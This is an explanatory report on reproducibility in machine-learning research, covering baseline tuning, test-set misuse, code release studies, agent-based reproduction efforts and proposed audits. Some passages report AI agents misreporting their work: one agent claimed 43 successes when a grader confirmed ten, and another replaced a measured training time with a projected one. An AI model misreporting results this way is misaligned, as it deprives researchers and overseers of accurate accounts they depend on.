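Authors also choose how much effort to spend on rival methods. Zhu and colleagues tuned old and new models on the same splits and compared them on measures including Recall@20, the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the model's top 20 suggestions. On the Amazon books data, ItemKNN, a simple method from 2001, scored 0.0736, while LightGCN, a well-known neural network from 2020, had a published score of 0.0411. LightGCN scored higher on another dataset, Gowalla, with 0.1830 to ItemKNN's 0.1570. But a paper that left ItemKNN out, or ran it with default settings, could easily have presented a weaker model as progress.

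The audit of generative recommenders similarly found that recent papers either left out SASRec, an established model, or trained it with an objective that, according to the audit, put it at a disadvantage. *Codebook-Based Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation* warns that readers can then credit a gain to a new design when it came from the split, a weak baseline or a change in the scoring code.

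Another choice is the metric used to decide which version of a model to keep. Dening and colleagues tested 10 survival methods on 49 datasets and selected hyperparameters by the C-index, by the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, or by the error in the predicted survival time. Models selected by either of the first two metrics beat a simple baseline at predicting survival time in only about half of cases, compared with 72% for models selected by the error in time. A paper that names the final metric but not the selection metric therefore omits a choice that can reverse its conclusion.

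Selection does the most harm when authors use the test set for it. Suppose a team tries ten variants of a model on the test set of 200 records, and all are truly 90% accurate. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 93% on average, by luck alone. Real variants make many of the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, but it always favours whoever tried more variants. The right procedure is to choose a model on validation data and score only that model on the test data.

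Reporting the best of several runs has a similar effect. Ivchenko's three patient-separated FPN runs had a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Reporting only the best run would typically have raised the score by about 0.04, or a fifth, with no change to the method. Zhu and colleagues found that many recent models for predicting clicks differ by less than 0.1% once properly tuned, so a little luck could decide their ranking. A paper should report the number of runs and whether its score is the mean or the best.

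Released code can show some of these choices, such as the averaging rule or a search that reads the test file. It seldom shows how often the authors looked at the test scores before settling on the final version, and the dataset can't show this either. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) therefore asks authors to track and disclose every use of the test set, and to say whether the studies they compare against used the same split. *Model validation in machine learning* similarly asks how many times the authors opened the test set. Readers usually have to rely on the authors to record that number and report it honestly.

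## What happens when people reproduce papers with and without the authors' code?

Readers who have only a dataset's name and the paper's text must guess how the authors selected, split and scored the data. Researchers have to repeat published experiments to find out how often this stops readers from reaching the paper's conclusion. The 22-paper study by Gundersen and colleagues is the main source on this question because it compares papers that came with code to papers that did not.

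### Forty hours per paper

The team chose their original 30 papers by citation count, and by the time they wrote up the study, the median paper had 1,666 citations. The eight papers they could not attempt include the one on AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional player at the board game Go.

The team counted one method run on one dataset as one experiment, so a paper that tests three methods on four datasets has 12. They usually started with the first experiment for which they had the material and moved on to the next while they had time. They counted a reproduction as successful if it led to the same conclusion as the original experiment, and as failed otherwise.

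The reproducers counted a paper as a full success if every experiment they completed agreed with its reported results, a partial success if only some did, and a failure if none did. If they completed no experiments, they recorded no result.

| | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-and-data papers | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Data-only papers | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

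The team fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers with code (86%) and five of the 15 without it (33%). Five of the 22 labels it published for individual papers do not follow these definitions. For example, a 2014 paper on classifying hyperspectral images is labelled "failed", although the team completed six of its 16 experiments and all six agreed with the paper. Applying the definitions to the figures for each paper gives the totals in the table, so the totals are probably right and the five labels wrong.

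A paper could count as a "full success" even if the team completed only some of its experiments. The five code-and-data papers in that column contain 55 experiments, of which the team completed 19. For one of the five, it completed one experiment out of ten. The team did not complete all the experiments in any code-and-data paper. It did so for three data-only papers, but only one of these was a full success, and that paper had one experiment. The 86% is therefore the share of papers for which a capable team with the code and data could confirm at least one experiment within a week's work.

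Having the code also seems to have saved time. The team recorded an average of 25 hours for papers with code and data and 35 for the others. The true difference is uncertain, because they recorded 40 hours for any attempt they abandoned as hopeless, even if they had spent less.

### Where the data went wrong

The team listed 20 types of problem and noted which papers had each one. Four of them concern the gap between a dataset's name and the data that the authors used:

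| Problem | Papers with the problem | Of these, not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset online did not match the one the paper specified | 5 | 5 |
| The authors used a subset but did not specify which | 1 | 1 |
| The authors did not share the preprocessed or augmented data | 4 | 3 |
| The authors did not describe the split | 4 | 4 |

Three of the four problems occurred only in papers that the team could not reproduce. The unspecified subset occurred only once, and half of the 22 papers could not be reproduced, so its case is not evidence of a link. The other two are better evidence. If problems fell on papers at random, the chance of all five mismatches landing among the 11 unsuccessful papers would be about 1 in 57, and the chance of all four undescribed splits landing there would be about 1 in 22. But among 20 types of problem, one or two such patterns could easily be luck.

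The team concluded that documenting data well matters more than documenting code well. It is plausible that good data documentation matters, but their sample can't support the comparison with code. Problems such as an unclear code version arise mainly in papers that come with code, and only one of those seven failed, which is too few failures to show how much code problems matter. The team also fitted a statistical model that used the 20 problems to sort the papers into successes and failures. It classified 91% of them correctly, but a high score was to be expected with 20 variables, 22 papers and no test set.

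It is also hard to separate the data problems from the missing code. Only one paper that shared both code and data failed, so at least four of the five dataset mismatches and at least three of the four undescribed splits were in papers that shared only data. Their code would often have shown which files the authors loaded and how they split them. The missing code and the inadequate data description may therefore be the same cause of failure in these papers.

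Psychology researchers have measured the effect of preprocessing more directly. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* that 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 articles from one journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Brodeur and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the work done before the analysis, such as cleaning the data, excluding people and constructing variables. These articles are not about machine learning, but someone who downloads a benchmark and has to guess how the paper filtered it is in much the same position as the teams that started from raw data.

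### Could the gap be luck?

Seven and 15 are very small samples. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of underlying rates that fit a small count, is 49% to 97% for six out of seven and 15% to 58% for five out of 15, so the two ranges overlap.

Fisher's exact test asks how often a gap at least this large would arise if code made no difference. Here, that means dealing the 11 successes out at random among the 22 papers. The two-sided answer is p ≈ 0.06, which is just short of the usual 0.05 threshold. This is suggestive evidence, but a few decisions about individual papers can change it a lot:

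| How to count | Code and data | Data only | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Gundersen and colleagues counted | 6 of 7 | 5 of 15 | 0.06 |
| Hyperspectral paper as a failure, following its label | 5 of 7 | 5 of 15 | 0.17 |
| Two papers with compiled programs as code-and-data papers | 6 of 9 | 5 of 13 | 0.39 |
| Leaving out papers with no result | 6 of 7 | 5 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Full successes only | 5 of 7 | 1 of 15 | 0.004 |

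Most alternatives weaken the result, but the strictest definition of success makes it much stronger. It therefore seems fair to believe the gap is real without trusting its size.

Counting experiments instead of papers appears to reverse the result. The published percentages imply that 20 of the 45 completed experiments agreed for code-and-data papers (44%), compared with 41 of 74 for data-only papers (55%). But one code-and-data paper failed all 24 experiments that the team completed, and one data-only paper accounts for 46 of the 74. Without these two papers, the figures are 20 of 21 (95%) and 7 of 28 (25%). Experiments from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, so it makes more sense to count papers.

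Even if the gap isn't due to chance, the code might not be the cause. Authors who release code may also write clearer papers, check their results more carefully or work on methods that are easier to run. To isolate the effect of the code, someone would have to give the same paper to two similar teams and withhold the code from one. Gundersen and colleagues compared different papers, and their sample is too small to adjust for other differences between the papers.

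Seven of the ten unsuccessful data-only attempts ran out of time, and writing a program from scratch takes longer than running one. With 200 hours per paper, some of these attempts would probably have succeeded. The study is therefore better evidence that code makes reproduction faster than that reproduction requires code.

### From 22 papers to an estimate of 64%

For their 2024 estimate, Coakley and colleagues multiplied the shares of code-and-data papers (64%) and data-only papers (27%) by these two success rates:

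0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64

The share of papers with code and data and the estimated share of papers that can be reproduced are both 64% by coincidence. For 2014, the same calculation gives an estimated reproducible share of 0.11 × 0.86 + 0.57 × 0.33 = 0.28.

The remaining 9% of the 2024 papers relied on private data. Coakley and colleagues say they excluded these papers from the estimate, but their calculation includes them in the total with a success rate of zero. Excluding them would raise the estimate from 64% to 70%.

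Because the success rates are held fixed, the estimate rises from 28% to 64% only because sharing changed. The size of the rise depends on the gap between the 86% and 33% success rates. If code made no difference and half of all papers with open data were reproducible, the overall rate in the 22-paper study, the estimate would have risen only from 34% to about 46%. The table shows the estimates under other readings of the same 22 papers.

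| Success rates (code and data; data only) | Estimate for 2014 | Estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Published: 86% and 33% | 28% | 64% |
| Bottom of both Wilson intervals: 49% and 15% | 14% | 35% |
| Top of both Wilson intervals: 97% and 58% | 44% | 78% |
| Compiled programs counted as shared code: 67% and 38% | 29% | 53% |
| Full successes only: 71% and 7% | 12% | 48% |

The second row is too pessimistic and the third too optimistic, because the two rates are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. Coakley and colleagues therefore also ran a simulation that varies the rates independently. Neither method accounts for the possibility that the 22 papers are unrepresentative.

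The papers date from 2012 to 2016, and all of them are famous, which probably makes them easier to reproduce than an ordinary conference paper. A typical 2024 paper may also need much more computing power. On the other hand, researchers now have better software libraries, and the code for recent papers has had less time to break.

Code in 2024 may also be less complete than the code behind the 86%. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues examined 100 papers and found code for 87, but their system could locate the code behind every result it traced in only eight. Coakley and colleagues use their rate to estimate that about 7,265 papers from 2024 are reproducible, a figure far more precise than 22 old papers can justify. It is safer to conclude that authors release much more than they did in 2014, which has probably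 made a larger share of papers reproducible.

### 255 papers rebuilt without the authors' code

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) provides the strongest evidence against the 33% data-only rate. It reports one person's attempts, over several years, to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. Raff succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%, nearly twice the data-only rate. The Wilson interval is 57% to 69%, which barely overlaps the interval for the data-only result of five out of 15, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

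His criterion was also fairly strict. A paper counted as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For comparisons between methods, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to match. If a paper claimed a speed-up of several hundred times, he accepted any speed-up of the same order of magnitude. One confirmed experiment was enough for a partial success in the 22-paper study, but it would usually not have been enough here.

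Other differences explain why his rate could still be higher:

- **Time.** He set no limit. One paper took four and a half years of intermittent work.
- **Expertise.** Most of the attempts were for JSAT, a machine-learning library that he wrote. He chose methods that interested him, and a sizable part of the sample consists of well-known methods that lecture notes also explain. Gundersen and colleagues had to work on whatever was most cited.
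- **Exclusions.** If he read the authors' code before succeeding, he removed the paper from the sample. This kept the test independent, but it probably removed some papers that had defeated him.
- **Help from authors.** He emailed the authors of 50 papers. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and with only one of the other 24.

Gundersen and colleagues, who did not email any authors, misread Raff's results when they say his emails raised his rate from 63.5% to 84%. The higher figure covers only the 26 papers whose authors replied. The emails also don't explain the whole gap between the two studies' rates. Even if all 22 papers he reproduced from that group would have failed without a reply, he would still have reproduced 140 of the 255, or 55%.

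Gundersen and colleagues disagree with Raff about whether his 63.5% reproduction rate is too high or too low. They think it is probably too high for machine learning as a whole, because of his narrow choice of topics and the experience he built up. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, a more informal account in The Gradient, Raff calls the rate a lower bound, because specialists in other areas might succeed where he failed. He reproduced none of the Bayesian or fairness papers he tried, but doesn't conclude that those fields are irreproducible. Both points seem right, since the rate is probably higher than a newcomer would achieve in a week and lower than the right expert could achieve with unlimited time.

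He also compared 26 features of the papers with the outcomes and found no significant relationship between success and whether the authors had released code (p = 0.213). He never used the released code, so he was testing whether papers with released code are easier to reproduce without it. Apparently they are not, or not by much. People sometimes cite this result as evidence that sharing code doesn't help, but he didn't test whether having the code helps someone reproduce a paper, which is the question Gundersen and colleagues studied.

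This finding weakens one rival explanation for the gap between 86% and 33%. If the gap arose because authors who release code write clearer papers or choose easier methods, Raff should also have found their papers easier to reproduce. This evidence is not conclusive, because he worked on different papers and his test could have missed a modest relationship.

The two studies also disagree about hyperparameters. In Raff's sample, papers that gave them in full were clearly more likely to be reproduced. In the 22-paper study, six papers left out some of these settings, and the team still reproduced four of them. The likely reason is that some of the missing settings were in the code, which Raff did not allow himself to open, so he needed the text of a paper to be much more complete.

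His best predictor was readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a working draft of the method. He reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. But a method that is easy to implement also needs fewer readings, so this measure partly reflects how easy the method is. He never succeeded with a paper that needed a cluster of computers, although he had access to one. Rates from older papers may therefore not apply to recent ones, which need clusters more often.

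### AI agents as reproducers

People can't rerun thousands of papers a year, but AI agents may be able to. The best recent evidence on the effect of code comes from *RECLAIM*, in which Salunkhe and colleagues gave 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers to four agents, and each agent had one attempt per paper. The team chose one target number for each paper in advance. For SharpZO, the agent had to reach 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, within a stated tolerance. The agents received the paper, links to whatever the authors had released and a limited amount of time on graphics processors.

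A separate language model graded each attempt from its logs and output files, not from the agent's own account of its success. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only ten of its attempts. Three people also graded the attempts without seeing the model's scores, and the F1 between their verdicts and the model's was 0.82.

| Tier | What the authors released | Strongest agent overall (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | Best agent in the tier |
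|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | 14 of 34 (41%) | 41% |
| Retrain | Code and data | 9 of 33 (27%) | 27% |
| Reimplement | No code; public data | 4 of 33 (12%) | 15% |

In the Reimplement tier, which corresponds to data-only papers, the four agents succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts (10%), compared with 60 of 268 (22%) in the two tiers with code. The success rate was therefore a little over twice as high with code. In the 22-paper study it was about two and a half times as high, so the two studies agree quite well on the ratio, though their absolute rates are far apart. The effect of having the weights as well as the code is less certain. The difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash could be due to chance, and the other three agents did about equally well in both tiers with code.

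When agents had no code, their most common mistake was to implement the method without checking any part of it against a number in the paper. This happened in 63 of the 400 attempts, 38 of them in the Reimplement tier. The successful agents tended to test a rebuilt component before using their budget on it. Lack of computing power was rarely the problem, since the average failed attempt used 29% of its budget.

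The absolute rates reflect the limits of these agents more than the papers. Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the files for the Run tier were available, yet the best agent failed on most of those papers. Nobody repeated the experiments by hand, so people might also fail to reproduce some targets. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and the strongest current models would probably score higher. The advantage of having code could be slightly inflated, because the agents may have seen some of the released repositories in training. The tiers also contain different papers, as in the 22-paper study.

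Salunkhe and colleagues give the share of NeurIPS papers in each tier so that readers can reweight the results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rates imply that it would reproduce about 30% of the papers that belong to a tier. The 64% comes from the same kind of calculation, and the gap between the two results shows how much such an estimate depends on who does the reproducing and what counts as success.

Two larger efforts in the summer of 2026 used agents to check papers from the ICML conference. SAI, a company co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, reviewed all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation, or 0.7% of submissions. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, 104 of these papers had open code and SAI completed 105 full reproductions. It confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. The median paper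 had 28% to 30% of its claims confirmed.

A second Chinese report, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), gives the same 34 and eight but takes them from a group of 92 papers with at least five claims each, so the share above 80% is either 8% or 9%. That is far below the 86%, even though these papers are among the most highly selected in the field and most came with code. The main reason is probably that SAI counted the share of all claims, while the 22-paper study required only one confirmed experiment. SAI's agents, like those in *RECLAIM*, may also have failed where a person would have succeeded. Neither report compares papers with and without code.

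The other effort was a public contest organised by Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers. Its goal, according to Hugging Face's guide for participating agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, was to reproduce the main claims of every paper at the conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people took part and their agents examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and rated 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, a participant had refuted or disputed at least one claim.

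These figures aren't broken down by whether the authors released code, so they can't settle the question either, though Abid mentions missing artifacts as a common reason for inconclusive results. The rules were also more lenient than *RECLAIM*'s in one respect. If a paper relied on an expensive commercial model, Hugging Face let participants replace it with a similar open one and still get credit for a full reproduction, as long as the model wasn't the paper's contribution.

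Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers. A participant describes one such case in a Hugging Face discussion. One person tested a claim at the extreme end of a parameter's range and found it false. Another tested values further inside the range and found it true, attributing a miss near the boundary to slow convergence. The judge accepted both submissions because it graded each on its own evidence.

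## Is a benchmark plus released code enough?

Some benchmarks settle much more than which dataset to use. Their organisers also freeze the test records, publish the split or score everyone's predictions with one program. This makes results much easier to compare. Johnson and colleagues got exactly the right number of patients for the frozen PhysioNet subset, and teams that use the same BARS split can copy each other's scores. But each arrangement fixes only some steps of the experiment:

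| Arrangement | What it fixes | What it leaves to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen test set | Which records count towards the score | Training records, preprocessing, tuning, scoring |
| Published split files | Training, validation and test records | Preprocessing, tuning, extra training data, scoring |
| Shared scoring program | How predictions become a number | Everything before the predictions |
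| Hidden-label server | Test records and scoring | Training, tuning, extra training data |
| Recorded task on OpenML | Dataset, column to predict, splits, scoring | Preprocessing, training, tuning, extra training data |

Organisers of a hidden-label server publish the test inputs but withhold the correct answers. Researchers upload their predictions and get back a score, so they can't train on the answers or choose the averaging method that favours their results. But the organisers don't see how a team produced its predictions. A team can still train on the unlabelled test inputs, which Hicsonmez and colleagues list as a bad practice. If the server accepts many submissions, a team can also try several variants and keep the best-scoring one.

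Hicsonmez and colleagues have seen authors raise their server scores with techniques that they barely mention in the paper and leave out of the released code. One is test-time augmentation, in which the model labels several altered copies of an image (mirrored, for example) and the program combines the answers. Another is ensembling, which combines the predictions of several models. The same authors then present the basic version of their method on a dataset with public answers, where anyone can reproduce it. A reader who does so might wrongly assume that the server score is reproducible too. Hicsonmez and colleagues are reporting their own experience, mainly in labelling image pixels, and give no counts, so it is unclear how common this is.

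OpenML, a public platform for machine-learning experiments, can record more of the chain than the other arrangements. Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *OpenML*. A "task" specifies the dataset, the column to predict and the split. A "flow" describes the algorithm or script, with its settings and the software it needs. A "run" holds the predictions from applying a flow to a task. OpenML's server calculates the scores from the uploaded predictions, so two runs on the same task can't differ in how they average F1.

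Researchers train the model on their own computers after downloading the whole dataset. Nobody can tell from a run whether the researcher tuned the model on the test records or added data from elsewhere. Bischl and colleagues acknowledge that OpenML can't guarantee reproducibility by itself.

Few researchers use OpenML to record their experiments. Bischl and colleagues read 1,528 papers that cite OpenML. About 74% used its datasets, but only 27 papers (1.8%) uploaded experimental results, and 20 of those had a core OpenML contributor among their authors. One obstacle is that researchers must link each result to an existing task and flow before they can upload it. Journals and conferences also give them little reason to upload results.

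### What goes wrong with released code

Released code can answer many of the questions that a benchmark leaves open, but only if it is the code that produced the results. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, released code may do something different from what the paper describes, lack a processing step that contributed to the published score, or contain mistakes that would invalidate the experiment. For example, they have come across authors who excluded difficult samples from testing.

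The largest collection of such problems comes from people who tried to use the code. On GitHub, users can report a problem with a repository by opening an "issue". Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected 7,553 issues about reproducibility from the repositories of 1,149 papers at NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. They used a language model to pick out the relevant issues and sorted them into four types:

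- **Immediate crash:** the code fails at startup, for example because a module is missing.
- **Late crash:** the code fails partway through training or evaluation, for example because it runs out of memory.
- **Silent wrong setup:** the released settings, weights, data or evaluation path don't match the paper, even if the scripts run without an error.
- **Silent wrong number:** the code finishes but gives a result that disagrees with the paper.

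Silent wrong setups were the most common type at every conference, accounting for 52% to 59% of the issues. The category is broad and probably includes many missing files as well as wrong settings. Still, these figures suggest that checking whether the code runs would miss a large share of what users complain about.

The 1,149 papers are only about 9% of those at the conferences. Hicsonmez and colleagues similarly found open complaints about installation or reproducibility for about 5% of the repositories they downloaded for 2025. These low figures may only mean that few people had tried the code. Li and colleagues had an AI agent inspect three ICLR 2026 repositories with no reported issues, and it listed 18 problems. They checked these by hand and found that 14 were well supported, three were real but overstated and one was unfounded.

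Chen could reach artifacts for 59 of the 104 papers on confirming software vulnerabilities, and sampled 18 of those artifacts to run. Ten completed their workflow as released, and one more did after Chen repaired its software environment. If the 18 are typical of the 59, only about a third of the 104 papers have an artifact that runs.

Code that runs may still not do what its authors claim. In a separate test, Chen reran 30 cases from one benchmark in which the code had appeared to confirm a vulnerability, this time on software in which developers had fixed the flaw. The code gave the same signal in 20 of the 30 cases, so in those cases the signal was not evidence of the flaw. All 30 cases come from one paper's artifact, so the proportion could be very different elsewhere.

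### Rerunning 1,463 results from papers with code

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, tested released code in more depth. Of the 742 papers that ICML 2026 had selected as "spotlights", 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. The team drew 50 of these at random and dropped 14, six because code or other files were unavailable, four because the experiments needed too much computing power, and four because they depended on closed commercial models. They took 1,463 results for the papers' own methods from the main tables of the other 36 papers.

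Five people, each on a separate server, tried to obtain these results from the authors' code with help from coding agents. They could repair the code and fill in missing details, but they were not allowed to adjust an experiment until its result matched.

| Outcome | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched; the five attempts varied little | 701 | 47.9% |
| Matched; the five attempts varied by more than 10% of the published score | 328 | 22.4% |
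| Ran, but did not match | 183 | 12.5% |
| Did not run, because of missing files, software dependencies or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing power or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

In total, they matched 1,029 results, or 70.3%. A result matched if the published score fell inside an interval around the mean of the five attempts. The interval extends about three standard deviations on either side of the mean (2.776 × s × √(1 + 1/5), where s is the standard deviation of the attempts), with a minimum of 1% of the mean. For example, if the five attempts scored 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, the mean would be 72 and s would be 1.58, so any published score from 67.2 to 76.8 would match.

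This is a reasonable way to allow for chance, because a published score is only one draw. But it makes noisier experiments easier to match, so 70.3% is a fairly generous count. The count also leaves out the rival methods, for which authors often don't release code. The 36 papers had already passed a filter for working links and experiments that were feasible to run, so the share for the whole conference would be lower.

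Missing files, missing dependencies and faulty code stopped nearly three times as many results as a lack of computing power or access. The 183 mismatches are harder to explain, because Wang and colleagues followed the paper when it disagreed with the code. The unmodified code might have produced some of the published numbers. Such disagreements seem common. In a separate analysis, AI agents compared the papers with their code and listed 238 contradictions, which affected 669 results, at least 46% of those in the study. In one case, the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) was ten times as high in the code as in the paper. Nobody checked the 238 contradictions by hand, and many may have little effect on the scores.

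Even some of the results that people matched needed repairs first. One paper on shrinking neural networks used TinyImageNet, a public image benchmark. The paper's released loading script gave all 10,000 validation images the same label, without any error message. With this script and the benchmark's official validation images, a standard network had a validation loss (a measure of its errors) of 8.898. After an agent sorted the images by their true labels, the loss was 2.288, close to the published 2.303. The authors had probably sorted the images on their own computer and left that step out of the release.

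Another paper compared formulas by a distance measure but did not specify how to combine the four distances, and the code that filled in the table was missing. One agent added the distances and reported 60, but the published figure was their average, 15.

### Which remedy would catch which problem

People have proposed several remedies for these problems. Authors could publish a minimum set of files with every paper. Reviewers could check training logs and recompute scores before accepting a paper. A conference could have an AI agent run the code and ask the authors about anything that looks wrong. After publication, journals could award badges to papers whose results an independent team has confirmed. Nobody has tested these remedies side by side, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on how each one would work.

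| Problem | Minimum release | Checks by reviewers | Audit with author replies | Badge after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated filtering or split | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | If the team writes its own code |
| Scoring differs from the paper | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Usually |
| Code does not run | Only if someone tries it | No | If the run is short | Yes |
| Settings in the code contradict the paper | If a reader compares them | Often, from the logs | Sometimes | Sometimes |
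| Undisclosed extras behind a hidden-label score | Rarely | No | Rarely | Usually |
| Invented predictions | No | No | Sometimes | Usually |

### A minimum release

A useful minimum would be the processing code, the split files, the configuration, a description of the software environment, the model's prediction for each test item and the scoring script. These files would let a reader recover the exact records, repeat the training and recompute the published number.

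Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on how much such files help. They had an agent repair each paper's code and package it with the environment setup, scripts that launch each experiment, and a guide explaining the choices. They then gave fresh agents either the original code or the package and asked them to reproduce the 1,029 results that people had matched. On average across four models, the agents reproduced 76.4% of the results with the original code and 92.6% with the package.

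A smaller test on 287 results from 12 papers removed one part of the package at a time. The success rate was 93.0% with the full package and fell by 5.2 percentage points without the repaired code, 4.5 without the environment, 3.8 without the guide and 3.1 without the launch scripts. This was a single run with one model, so the order of the four could easily be luck, but removing any of them seems to lower the success rate. The test did not cover split files or predictions.

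Building the package cost about $140 per paper in model fees, not counting graphics processors. Later agents spent less because they had less to work out, but recovering the cost would take 8 to 13 reproduction attempts, depending on the model. Most papers will never get that many, so reliability is a stronger reason to build the package than savings. Authors could probably build it for less, since they already have an environment where the code runs.

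Hicsonmez and colleagues reject the usual reasons for not releasing code. They don't accept a lack of time to polish it, because messy software casts doubt on the results, and they don't accept a developer's departure either. To companies that want to protect their work, they respond that if the paper contains enough detail for competitors to rebuild the method, secrecy gains the company little time, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. This argument is a bit too simple, because outsiders can still test a released model without its training code.

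Released code can also stop working as the software libraries it uses change. Authors often respond by packing the right versions into a container, a sealed copy of the environment. If the container downloads its data from a server, it stops working when the server changes. OpenML used to keep its servers compatible with all older software, but Bischl and colleagues explain that its volunteers could not sustain the work. Putting the data inside the container is safer when the licence allows it.

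### Checks before publication

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that reviewers check two things that authors already have. The first is the training log, which records the size of the dataset, the settings and how the error fell during training. Reviewers can use it to detect training on more data than the authors reported. Suppose a benchmark has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the authors report ten passes through the training images in batches of 100, which takes 5,000 steps. If the log shows 6,000 steps, reviewers would have reason to suspect that the test images were in the training set.

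For the other check, reviewers would run the paper's evaluation code on the submitted predictions and compare the resulting score with the reported one. The conference would publish a rating for each check, from consistent to inconsistent, with "unavailable" as the default.

These checks take far less time than reviewing a paper, and authors would not have to disclose their training code. But a log and score can be consistent even when there is data leakage or the outputs are forged. Authors could also claim an exemption for private data, very large output files or experiments on hidden-label servers. That last exemption is understandable, since authors don't have the labels either, but it covers the scores that Hicsonmez and colleagues suspect depend on undisclosed tricks.

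Researchers disagree about whether such checks require too little or too much. VLDB, a database conference, already requires authors to submit their code. Chris Drummond, a long-standing critic of reproducibility requirements, argues that requiring code would reduce acceptance decisions to narrow technical criteria and that misconduct does little harm in practice.

An agent can also read the code for a reviewer. Li and colleagues gave agents the paper and the repository, but did not let them run anything, and compared their findings with the issues that users had reported. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, cost $1.26 per paper. Among its first ten findings, it described at least one reported problem exactly for 60% of the ICLR 2026 papers, and came close to one for 90%. The 90% is somewhat too high, because a person who checked 100 of the claimed matches rejected 16. The agent was weakest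 on late crashes and wrong numbers, which are hard to spot without running the code.

Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, went further and had an agent run the code for all 36 papers in their audit at the STAI-X 2026 conference. For each figure and table, each paper's authors filled in a checklist with the command to run, the expected output and anything they could not share. The agent then had 30 minutes for each one. If it found a problem and a human reviewer agreed, the paper's authors had to respond before the conference would publish the paper.

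The audit covered 133 figures and tables and found 20 problems in ten papers, with nine of the problems in a single paper. Fourteen concerned missing code. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers closed all 20 cases. That is a good result for a process that took the agent under an hour per paper in later timed runs. But a closed case doesn't mean anyone reproduced the result. The agent recommended closing six of the cases after confirming only that the missing code had been added. For 68 of the 133 items, it recorded that full reproduction would exceed its time or resources.

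The authors' answers could make such an audit more accurate or just more lenient. Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on the ten papers with the checklists left blank. The agent asked for action in 72% of its assessments, compared with 58% when it had the authors' answers. Some of the extra requests were surely needless, since authors can explain that data are private or that a full run takes days. But for one paper, the agent followed the checklist and built a table from saved results in all three runs without looking further. With a blank checklist, one agent traced the numbers back to the code that generated the data and found a threshold different from the one in the paper. The verdicts also varied between runs with the same checklists, with the agent flagging 22, 25 and 21 of the same 39 figures and tables.

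Any audit by agents also needs a check on the agents. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the original code, 869 of its numbers matched the published ones, but a second system rejected 173 of those because the agent had not measured them properly. In another case, an agent that was supposed to time a training run replaced the measured 32.5 seconds with a projected 206. Matching numbers are therefore weak evidence without the logs and scripts behind them.

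### Badges after publication

In *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification by Journals is Possible*, López-Moreno, Dolores-Cuenca and Kim (2026) propose that journals keep checking papers after publication. Any independent team could submit a report with its code, a comparison with the published results and details of its hardware and software. Ideally, the paper's original reviewers would assess the report. The journal would then add one of two ACM badges, "reproduced" (with the authors' artifacts) or "replicated" (without them). An article could earn each badge once.

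López-Moreno and colleagues found no such mechanism at the 11 journals they surveyed. That may be too strong, because Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a track at one of the 11, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, for papers that validate its earlier articles.

The scheme's main advantage is that an outside team can spend months on a paper, while a reviewer has a few hours. The team could also be students, who would be able to list on their CVs work that now goes unrecognised. Some of the extra work would fall to editors and reviewers, who would have to return to papers they had finished with. López-Moreno and colleagues think this work is small compared with running the experiments, but they have not tried the scheme.

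Another objection is that only rich institutions can check the largest experiments. López-Moreno and colleagues compare this to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which runs two detectors so that each can confirm the other's findings, because nobody else could afford to check them. Limiting the number of badges per paper might spread the effort more widely, but it wouldn't make a large model cheaper to train. Teams could also invent reports, and the proposal relies largely on the risk to their reputations to deter them.

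Volunteer schemes have had mixed success. A website for reporting papers that nobody could reproduce had 24 entries when López-Moreno and colleagues looked, and the papers' authors had successfully contested ten. The ICML contest drew many participants, so people will do this work if it is part of an event and agents do most of the labour.

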